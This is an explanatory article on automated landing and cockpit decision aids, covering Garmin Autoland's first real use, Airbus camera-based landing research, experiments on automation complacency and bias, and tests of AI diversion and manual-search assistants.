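Franklin says the system picks another airport if precipitation at the first exceeds the allowed level, but he gives no equivalent figure for wind. Public descriptions do not appear to include a crosswind limit, although the flight manual supplement for a particular aircraft may. A limit would also have a different role here than on an airliner, because an incapacitated pilot can't comply with it. It could only help the software rank runways, and even a poor runway may be better than no landing.

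A conscious pilot can deactivate the system and take control at any time. But Garmin expected the people on board to be passengers, so it designed the screens to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button. The system cannot go around, and The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 did not mention this. A pilot who saw the approach going wrong would have to disconnect the system and fly the go-around by hand.

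### The King Air in Colorado, 20 December 2025

Garmin says Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, landed and stopped on the runway.

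Neither pilot was incapacitated, but the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" throughout, and Denver7's *In a first plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* reported it as fact. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that these reports were wrong and came only from the automated messages. Another pilot had heard a crew member on the emergency frequency, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask. The tower controller apparently had not heard the crew member, and treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio.

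The operator said the crew deliberately left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. It also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which meant, for example, that the pilots could not take back the radios and keep the automatic flight path. In a recording that The Air Current describes, one pilot says they can talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replies that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

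The flight manual supplement limits the system to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also use it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* says Garmin also designed it for other emergencies, which does not match the supplement. The operator relied on the pilot in command's authority to depart from the rules in an emergency.

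Some pilots praised the crew and others condemned them. The operator's reasons for leaving the system on are fairly convincing for the descent, when cancelling would have added work while the crew dealt with an unexplained failure, but weaker for the landing. By then two conscious pilots were supervising a system that couldn't go around. Garmin had certified it to a lower standard of reliability than airliner autoland, on the grounds that a flight without a working pilot was likely to end badly anyway. The operator said the crew were ready to take over, but it is not clear that they had the training or information to recognise a fault in time.

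The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published a finding. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event.

The tower reported a wind from 350° at 6 knots, a crosswind of about 5 knots on Runway 30R, so the landing does not show how well automatic landing works in strong crosswinds. Garmin's executive vice president, Phil Straub, said that crosswind landings were particularly hard to program because pilots correct for the wind largely by intuition.

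### Landing by camera

Airbus is researching a way to guide an automatic landing without radio beams or satellites. Its Vision Landing Application uses machine learning to analyse the runway in images from onboard cameras. According to Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow’s cockpits* (2026), the aim is to provide an additional, independent source of position data, which could bring autoland to airports without advanced ground equipment and help when satellite signals are unavailable.

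Machine learning is useful here because a runway looks different at noon, at dusk and in rain, and engineers would struggle to write rules for every case. Once a program has found the runway's edges in the image, ordinary geometry can supply the position. In simplified form, with the apparent width as an angle in radians:

**distance to the runway ≈ runway width ÷ apparent width**

A runway 45 metres wide appears about 0.9° across from three kilometres away. If a small error in recognising the edges puts the program's measurement of that width off by 5%, its distance estimate is wrong by about 150 metres. An independent source such as the localiser or satellite navigation is therefore a valuable check.

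Airbus exhibited the application at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026 and invited visitors to try an "AI-assisted landing demonstration" (Airbus, 2026). According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the demonstration was meant to explain the technology and did not involve an aircraft landing. Airbus describes the work as research that is far from commercial certification.

The application builds on earlier projects. ATTOL, launched in 2018, explored whether an aircraft could taxi, take off and land using image recognition. DragonFly, from 2020, addressed harder conditions such as bad weather and late runway alignment. Optimate, launched in 2023, put an A350 cockpit on a road vehicle and is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight in an A350 test aircraft. Slides by Stoschek (2025), from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, show landing guidance at dusk and at night and large-scale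 statistical testing, but label the data as illustrative examples. Airbus's account of these projects does not give a failure rate, a landing accuracy or the wind conditions during testing.

The FAA's autoland guidance already allows a manufacturer to establish the flight path by sensing the runway surface, lights or markings, if it can show that the method works. The manufacturer would also have to show that the machine-learning part is reliable.

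An autoland crosswind limit also depends on how well the autopilot can align the aircraft and keep it on the runway, so better position data alone would not raise the limit. A crosswind may even make camera-based positioning harder. During a crabbed approach, the runway appears well to one side of the image from a camera fixed to the aircraft, and the view shifts quickly when the aircraft decrabs just before touchdown.

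## Why pilots over-rely on automation

During an automatic landing, the pilots spend most of their time watching for faults that almost never occur. People do this poorly, especially when they have other work to do. They also tend to accept a computer's advice without checking it, even when an instrument on the same panel contradicts it. Psychologists have studied both tendencies since the early 1990s, often with simple flight simulations. Their results matter to any crew that, like the crew of Southwest 1248, has a favourable figure on the screen and little time to question it.

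### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system poorly because one trusts it to work, as when a pilot stops checking the localiser needle during an autoland. Automation bias means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. For example, a pilot may see a calculator's positive stopping margin and never compare the wind with the crosswind limit, which the calculator may not check.

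Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the crew misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the crew follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. If the crosswind is too strong for a slippery runway, landing because no warning appeared is an omission error, and landing because an aid recommended the runway is a commission error. Both can cause the same accident, but some training reduces only commission errors.

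Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Others count both as automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. After a single omission error, an observer often cannot tell whether the pilot failed to look or looked and relied on the aid anyway.

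### Attention goes to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the first experiment to measure complacency, published as *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

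In one experiment, participants worked with an automated routine that detected malfunctions. For some, the share it detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions that the routine missed. Changing reliability apparently kept the others alert.

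Participants whose only task was to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because steering and fuel management competed for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found that complacency appears when people have manual tasks to do at the same time. Pilots are in this situation during an approach in a gusty crosswind, when the pilot flying is busy with the controls and the pilot monitoring has to attend to the radio, the checklist and the speed.

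Checking a reliable system less often than an unreliable one is not always a mistake. Checking the autopilot takes time away from monitoring the wind or the fuel, and a pilot who checked everything constantly would fly badly. Calling a pilot "complacent" therefore implies a standard for how often the pilot should look, but experimenters usually use only a relative one, such as how well another group did.

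A more reliable aid can also make its rare failures harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This doesn't mean that airlines would be safer with worse equipment. The share of cases in which an error gets past both the aid and the crew is:

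**uncaught errors = share of cases in which the aid is wrong × share of those errors the crew misses**

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 100 landings and the crew misses 20% of its errors. One landing in 500 then goes ahead on wrong advice. If engineers make the aid ten times as reliable but the crew now misses 70% of its errors, the figure is about one in 1,430. The better aid is still safer, but by a factor of about three rather than ten. A manufacturer that assumes the crew will still catch 80% of the errors will therefore overestimate the benefit.

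### The aid as a shortcut

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues tested whether people with an aid miss problems they would have noticed without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a 1999 journal article, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Each student had 100 of these events to respond to across the eight flights. Half the students had an automatic aid that announced events and told them what to do. It gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but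 that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the students without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

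The aid still improved the overall score. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 faulty ones. The aid does more harm than good if an error on a faulty event is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. If only one event in a hundred were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, that threshold would be about 24 times. A landing aid may well be wrong less than once in a hundred events, but a runway excursion also does far more than 24 times the harm of a minor slip.

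The students seem to have used the aid as a shortcut, since reading a message is quicker than finding the right gauge and interpreting it, and the message was usually right. This fits these results better than excessive trust in the ordinary sense. On average, the students followed the aid even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. They also didn't obviously put the attention they saved to good use, since they followed the target no better than the students without the aid and found the work just as hard.

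Professional pilots also make these errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. Asking pilots to confirm that they have checked may therefore not prevent such errors. A pilot may sincerely report that the wind was within limits because a favourable recommendation made that seem likely.

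### Responsibility shared with the machine

People may also put less effort into a task when they feel that the machine has taken over part of the responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, the students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made the most errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds. (One sentence in the report claims that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest, which does not fit its own figures.)

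These correlations come from only 39 students, who filled in the questionnaire after the flights. Some may have followed the aid and only later, when asked, described this as sharing responsibility. But people are known to work less hard in groups. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. It is plausible that people treat an aid somewhat like another member of the group, though this is harder to test than the effect of workload.

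Landing calculators may encourage over-reliance in a subtler way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they wrongly think its output reflects their own knowledge or input. A pilot who has typed in the wind, weight and braking action could easily come to see the stopping margin as his own calculation, although the most important assumptions may be ones he never entered. Nobody appears to have tested this with landing calculators.

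### Showing the situation or giving a command

The design of an aid affects how much harm its errors do. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two designs for a system that detects ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wing or the tail can cause a loss of control, and the correct response to one can make the other worse, so a pilot has to know where the ice is.

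The experimenters divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed only the icing condition, and the third had a command display that showed the pilot how to respond. Both aids helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

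Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. The study had only nine pilots per group, but the result makes sense. A pilot can carry out an instruction without thinking about the ice at all, but one who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies.

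Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better in routine conditions, and their workload tended to fall. But they performed worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of what the system was doing. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

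Landing aids fall on both sides of that boundary. A display of the crosswind component beside the limit analyses information, while a message recommending Runway 23 selects an action. A stopping margin formally counts as analysis, but a crew that treats it as a recommendation probably takes on some of the same risk. Because of the trade-off, a trial in which nothing goes wrong will favour the more automated design. Experimenters have to make the aid fail to find the design's drawbacks. Sarter and Schroeder did this, and Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment with 32 pilots did so to some extent by varying how much the system decided.

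### False alarms and disuse

Relying too little on automation can be just as dangerous. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting a system that would have helped "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse. A crew that has gone around several times because of false alerts will be slower to obey the next one, or may switch the system off if it can.

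Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. The share of alerts that are genuine is:

**genuine share = genuine alerts ÷ (genuine alerts + false alerts)**

Suppose an overrun alert detects 99% of dangerous approaches and also sounds on one safe approach in 1,000. If one approach in 100,000 is dangerous, 100,000 approaches produce about one genuine alert and 100 false ones. Only about 1% of the alerts are genuine, even though the system classifies 99.9% of approaches correctly.

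To a pilot, such a system seems worse than it is. A pilot who makes 300 landings a year for 30 years would hear about nine false alerts in 9,000 landings, and would have about a 9% chance of ever flying a truly dangerous approach. Most pilots would retire having heard only false alarms, and would learn from experience to ignore the alert. But a go-around takes a few minutes and some fuel, while an overrun can kill people, so obeying an alert can be sensible even if it is wrong 99 times in 100.

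Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more real dangers or detects them later. Engineers therefore have to consider how rare the danger is, how much harm a false alert does, and how crews will behave after hearing several. Real overrun systems may do much better than the imaginary one, but nobody outside the manufacturers can tell without published false-alarm rates.

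Disuse can also occur without any history of false alarms. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule such as "when in doubt, distrust the computer" would not have prevented this error.

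### Do the results apply to airline crews?

The exact error rates from the laboratory are a poor estimate of how often airline crews follow bad advice, because pilots may be more or less watchful than the students tested. Skitka's students met 12 faults in little more than an hour, whereas an airline pilot may use a landing calculator for years without seeing a wrong answer, which should make the pilot less watchful. On the other hand, pilots know their aircraft, have procedures for cross-checking, and will be on board if the landing goes wrong.

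Mosier and colleagues tested pilots, as did Sarter and Schroeder, and both groups found that relying on automation can hurt performance. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove complacency.

Expertise may still help with some tasks. Studies of AI advice to specialists, such as doctors, have produced conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed studies of people who use AI to analyse data and found that researchers disagreed on whether specialists showed automation bias, even among systems that suggested a single answer for the user to accept or reject. They add that nobody understands why some users over-trust AI while others avoid it.

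They observe that specialists depend less on an AI's explanation of a particular answer because they can often reach a decision from the raw data. This suggests that expertise should protect a crew when the pilots can check a recommendation themselves, as they can with a crosswind. An experienced pilot who knows the runway and the wind can estimate the crosswind component in a few seconds and notice when a recommendation must be wrong. No pilot can work out a stopping distance on slush in his head, so his expertise protects him much less there, and he depends on the calculator's assumptions and margins.

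### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from several countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which the experimenters said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

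In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the rounds analysed, against 9.0% for the public. A statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong AI advice estimated the rates at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6%). The public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

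Military education may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but there are other possible explanations. The experimenters surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. However, the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores.

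Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of rounds, which would make disuse far more common than overreliance, but this result is probably an artefact of how the rounds were counted. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If these were all real rejections, a figure of 44% would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct suggestions, since only half of the advice was correct.

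The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice is more reliable. Wrong advice could mislead only those who had started with the right answer. The cadets probably started with the right answer more often, which gave them more chances to make this error, yet they made it less often.

The most useful finding for pilots is probably that the cadets responded to information about testing. This suggests that people with suitable training can adjust their reliance on an aid if somebody tells them how much testing it has had. But identifying pictures in a survey is very different from flying an aircraft at 500 feet, and the experiment didn't measure omission errors.

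### Does AI make the problem worse?

The early experiments used scripted aids with planted errors. Kahn and colleagues also chose at random whether their "AI" would be right. The results therefore show how people respond to advice from a machine, whatever technique produces it, and there is no obvious reason why the effects would be absent with an aid that uses machine learning.

AI may strengthen pilots' tendency to over-rely on automation. When a fixed-rule aid receives a wrong input, its answer often looks odd, as when the Midway calculator showed better margins on a more slippery surface. The errors of current AI systems, as Kahn and colleagues point out, are often plausible. A language model can state a wrong crosswind limit as confidently as a right one, so the pilot loses a cue that might have prompted a check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international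 group of experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. That evidence mostly concerns general-purpose AI outside aviation, so it doesn't show how crews will behave, but it is a reason to test AI aids with crews before using them in flight.

### Training, accountability and a second pilot

Parasuraman and Manzey took a pessimistic view of remedies and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. One of Skitka's later experiments supports a slightly more hopeful view. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same simulated flying task. The experimenters gave them one of three kinds of training:

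| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told they must check them | 3.31 |
| Told about omission and commission errors, and to check | 2.59 |

Only the group that had the errors explained to them did significantly better than the others, making about a third fewer commission errors than the group given ordinary training. Ordering people to check had no reliable effect, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference either. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no kind of training reduced omission errors.

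This difference may arise because a wrong instruction gives the pilot something to check, which a trained pilot may remember to do, whereas an omission gives no prompt to look at the instruments. The 1993 experiment on complacency suggests that people keep checking automation when they have experienced changes in its reliability. An airline can't make its equipment fail in service for practice, but it can give crews wrong or missing advice in the simulator. It is uncertain how long the benefit would last on regular flights.

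Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. When they compared the pilots with one another afterwards, however, those who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment therefore gives airlines little reason to expect that requiring another signature on a form would reduce over-reliance.

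A second crew member should help, at least in theory. If each of two people misses 30% of the aid's omissions, and they look independently, then both will miss only 9%:

**chance that both miss a problem = chance that one misses it × chance that the other misses it**

In Skitka's experiment, working in pairs made no significant difference to either kind of error. The students averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six, or 31%. They had no crew training or standard calls, and the copilots also had to do multiplication problems, which were meant to represent radio and navigation work and gave them a reason not to watch the gauges. Skitka says that a companion study with professional two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

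The calculation depends on the two checks being independent, and in a cockpit they often aren't. Both pilots may read the same wrong figure from the same screen, and the second may already have heard the first say it looks fine. If the pilot monitoring works out the crosswind from the tower's report and looks up the limit before seeing the aid's result, an error in the aid cannot affect that check.

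## AI assistants for diversion and landing decisions

A crew that has to divert needs the weather, runway data, fuel on arrival and company preferences for several airports. Zhang and colleagues report that pilots gather this from separate sources, and at some airlines write it into a table by hand as part of FOR-DEC. Several research groups and companies are building assistants to do this faster. Some rank the airports with a formula, while others use a language model to search the aircraft's manuals. The assistants are at very different stages of development, and very few have published evidence of how they affect pilots' decisions.

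### Trials, products and company claims

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tried an AI assistant in a real aircraft. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, compares it to an advanced "Ctrl + F". The assistant runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when a pilot asks about a problem such as a warning light. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. The team wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed confusing failures. The team used a simulator at Stanford for failures too dangerous to try in flight, as FlightGlobal also reports.

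In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and they do not appear to have published them since. The trial therefore shows that pilots can use such a tool in flight, but not yet that they decide better with it. The most useful result would be how the pilots responded to any wrong advice from the assistant. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, is optimistic about the technology but says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that the industry "has a long way to go" in hardening it and earning trust.

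The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has finished a four-year project called LOKI, which included a demonstrator that suggests alternate routes and diversion airports. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know why the system recommended an option and what its limitations were, so that they could check the advice against their own experience. The article gives no error rate for the demonstrator. It does report that teams handled up to 25% more traffic, but in simulations of a separate assistant for air traffic controllers.

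Two other European projects are testing assistants meant partly for cockpits with fewer pilots. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* announces the first crewed flights with the DARWIN project's assistant, which was tested in simulated emergencies. The JARVIS project's assistant helped pilots in a simulator prepare for arrival and landing, among other tasks. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* lists what the researchers recorded, including where the pilots looked and what they decided, but does not yet report the findings.

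Kairós Aeroespacial says that its FOR-DEC AI organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and that the crew can trace its reasoning. The company does not appear to have published a test with pilots. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the system was among ten finalists from 50 entries in EASA's first "AI Olympics" in September 2026. People attending the conference voted for the winners, so a place in the final is neither an approval nor evidence that crews decide better with the system.

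In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits. One of them, Merlin Labs, is developing a system that flies the aircraft, and its chief executive told CNN that human error still causes 80% of accidents. Even if that figure is right, it does not show how many of those accidents an assistant would prevent, or how many new errors the assistant would introduce.

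### How a formula ranks airports

Zhang and colleagues' diversion assistant is the best-documented example of a scoring aid. The pilot first selects the type of emergency, which sets the criteria. The program then compares each airport with each criterion, such as the crosswind, the runway or the fuel left on arrival, and gives it a subscore. Falling short of a criterion costs more than exceeding it gains. Finally, the program weights the subscores, adds them up and recommends up to three of the airports with the highest totals:

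**airport score = sum of (weight × subscore) over all the criteria**

The developers tuned this formula by hand, without machine learning. The type of emergency matters because the same wind can be harmless in one case and critical in another. For example, the program might highlight a 16-knot crosswind after an engine failure but not in normal flight.

A weighted sum can recommend an airport where the crosswind is above the limit. Suppose each subscore is the margin divided by the requirement, tripled if the airport falls short, and all the weights are equal. In this example, the crosswind limit is 25 knots, the aircraft needs 2,000 metres of runway, and the crew wants 2,000 kg of fuel left.

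| Criterion | Airport A | Subscore | Airport B | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind | 28 kt | −0.36 | 15 kt | +0.40 |
| Runway length | 3,600 m | +0.80 | 2,400 m | +0.20 |
| Fuel on arrival | 3,000 kg | +0.50 | 2,200 kg | +0.10 |
| Total | | 0.94 | | 0.70 |

The formula ranks Airport A first because a long runway and spare fuel outweigh a crosswind 3 knots above the limit. Doubling the weight on crosswind would put Airport B ahead, 1.10 to 0.58. But in normal operation a crew can't trade a limit against runway length, whatever the weights. A safer program would exclude airports above the limit before scoring the rest, and leave the crew to decide whether an emergency justified an exception. Zhang and colleagues describe penalties for unmet criteria but no such exclusion, though their display would mark the unmet criterion in red.

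A scoring aid can also use the wrong limit. An engineer may have entered the dry-runway figure for all conditions, or the program may compare the limit with the steady wind and ignore gusts. Such errors recur in the same way, so once somebody notices one, the developer can correct it for every aircraft. Noticing it may take a while, though. The pilots in the experiment could see which criteria an airport failed, but not how much each one counted. Zhang and colleagues concede that their formula uses so many criteria that its recommendations can be as hard to explain as a neural network's.

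### How a language model answers from the manuals

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation so that a language model does not have to answer from memory. A program first finds relevant passages in a set of documents, and the model then writes an answer based on them. The assistant in the Learjet uses this technique. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe the steps in an earlier system from the same laboratory, built for a simulated Airbus A320neo:

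1. The program converts the manuals to text and cuts them into short, overlapping pieces.
2. A second model turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a pilot asks a question or a warning appears, the program turns the query into numbers in the same way and selects the ten pieces that match it most closely.
4. The language model receives those pieces with the flight data, the aircraft's warnings and the weather at nearby airports, and writes its advice.

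Searching by similarity of meaning is a poor way to find which crosswind limit applies. "Maximum crosswind, dry runway" and "maximum crosswind, wet runway" are almost the same phrase, so the search may rank the wrong one first. If the program cuts a table in two, a figure can lose the heading that identifies it as a takeoff limit. If nobody loaded the airline's manual, the search may find the demonstrated value in the AFM and miss the operator limit. At Little Rock, the 10-knot limit depended on both the wet runway and the low visibility, so a search would have had to find the rule for that combination.

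Even with the right passage, the model can misread it or fall back on general knowledge. Ignoring lucky guesses, the two steps combine like this:

**chance of a correct limit = chance of finding the right passage × chance of using it correctly**

If finding the right passages and answering from them each succeed 95% of the time, about one answer in ten is wrong. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) provides some evidence that the first step is the weaker one. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated a tool that answers questions by searching combat manuals. Its answers to five questions averaged 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the language model, and the main thing to improve was the relevance of the passages it found. The sample is small, and the ratings don't measure how often the answers were right.

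LeRAAT also made landing recommendations. In one simulated flight, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The system advised the pilot to continue the approach because more systems were likely to fail if the flight went on. That may well be good advice, but only if the wind and runway suit an aircraft with degraded controls and brakes. The three professional pilots who tried the system wanted it to have more information about runway directions, which any program needs to calculate a crosswind component. They liked its comparison of nearby airports, and those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, but with only three pilots and no comparison group, this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

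### When the manual contradicts general knowledge

A language model can give wrong advice even when it has the right manual. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested 23 volunteer pilots in simulated takeoffs from a hot, high-altitude airport in Colorado. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could search a set of documents including the aircraft's manuals. The other group had LISA, the researchers' own system, which compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

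In the second scenario, the aircraft's manual called for a takeoff with the flaps up. Most training aircraft take off better with a little flap, and the language model wrongly applied this to the test aircraft. Only two of the eleven pilots who had access to the model consulted it during that scenario, and both received bad advice and crashed. The other nine had stopped using it, which the researchers attributed to frustration and lost trust.

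Arnold and colleagues say the model led directly to the two crashes. It may have contributed, since it confirmed a mistake most pilots were already inclined to make. But seven of the eleven pilots in the group crashed, so even if the advice had made no difference, there would have been a 38% chance that both pilots who used it were among those seven.

All the pilots using LISA completed the same scenario safely. This is encouraging, but LISA drew on accident reports and the researchers modelled the scenarios on real accidents, so the test suited it. The two systems also differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show whether the timing, brevity or content of the warnings made the difference.

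Newer language models make the same kind of mistake. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks on two light aircraft, three times each. A model had to read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit, and it succeeded only if it reached every goal without breaking a safety rule. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs. On 20 tasks from scenarios where several models had given plausible reasons for departing from the aircraft's handbook, it succeeded in only 40% of runs, compared with 80% on a matched set of tasks. The models could not consult the emergency procedures, so an assistant with a good manual search should do better.

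The models were also inconsistent, succeeding in some runs and failing in others in 31% of the combinations of model and task. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 53% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, the figure would have been about 38%, so it seems to have failed repeatedly on particular tasks. Asking a model the same question twice will therefore expose some errors, but two matching answers are weak evidence that a crosswind limit is right. The crew needs to see the passage in the manual, including the conditions it applies to.

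### Testing recommendations on 32 pilots

Zhang and colleagues divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. Every group had a map and a table of the surrounding airports. The first group had nothing else. The second also received airport recommendations in an emergency. The third had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems from normal flight onwards but never recommended an airport. The fourth had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

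The researchers expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning, in which a pilot starts from the suggested airport and looks for problems with it. They expected continuous support to help pilots reason forward from the situation to their own choice of airport. Each pilot flew an A320 simulation alone and faced the same three scenarios in the same order.

In the first, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London. The researchers had added a fairly strong crosswind at Geneva to make a return less attractive, and the assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Thirty of the 32 pilots went there.

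In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The assistant recommended Casablanca, although pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather stay in Europe. To the researchers' surprise, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI assistant. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. Pilots may reach the same answer without an aid, so a high rate of agreement with it is not evidence of overreliance.

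The third scenario tested overreliance directly. Hamburg closed because of a power cut, and the assistant recommended Hanover, a plausible alternate with good ground connections. But the assistant did not consider traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which had filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant ignored anything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

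| Decision about Hanover | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected it because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Went elsewhere for other reasons | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

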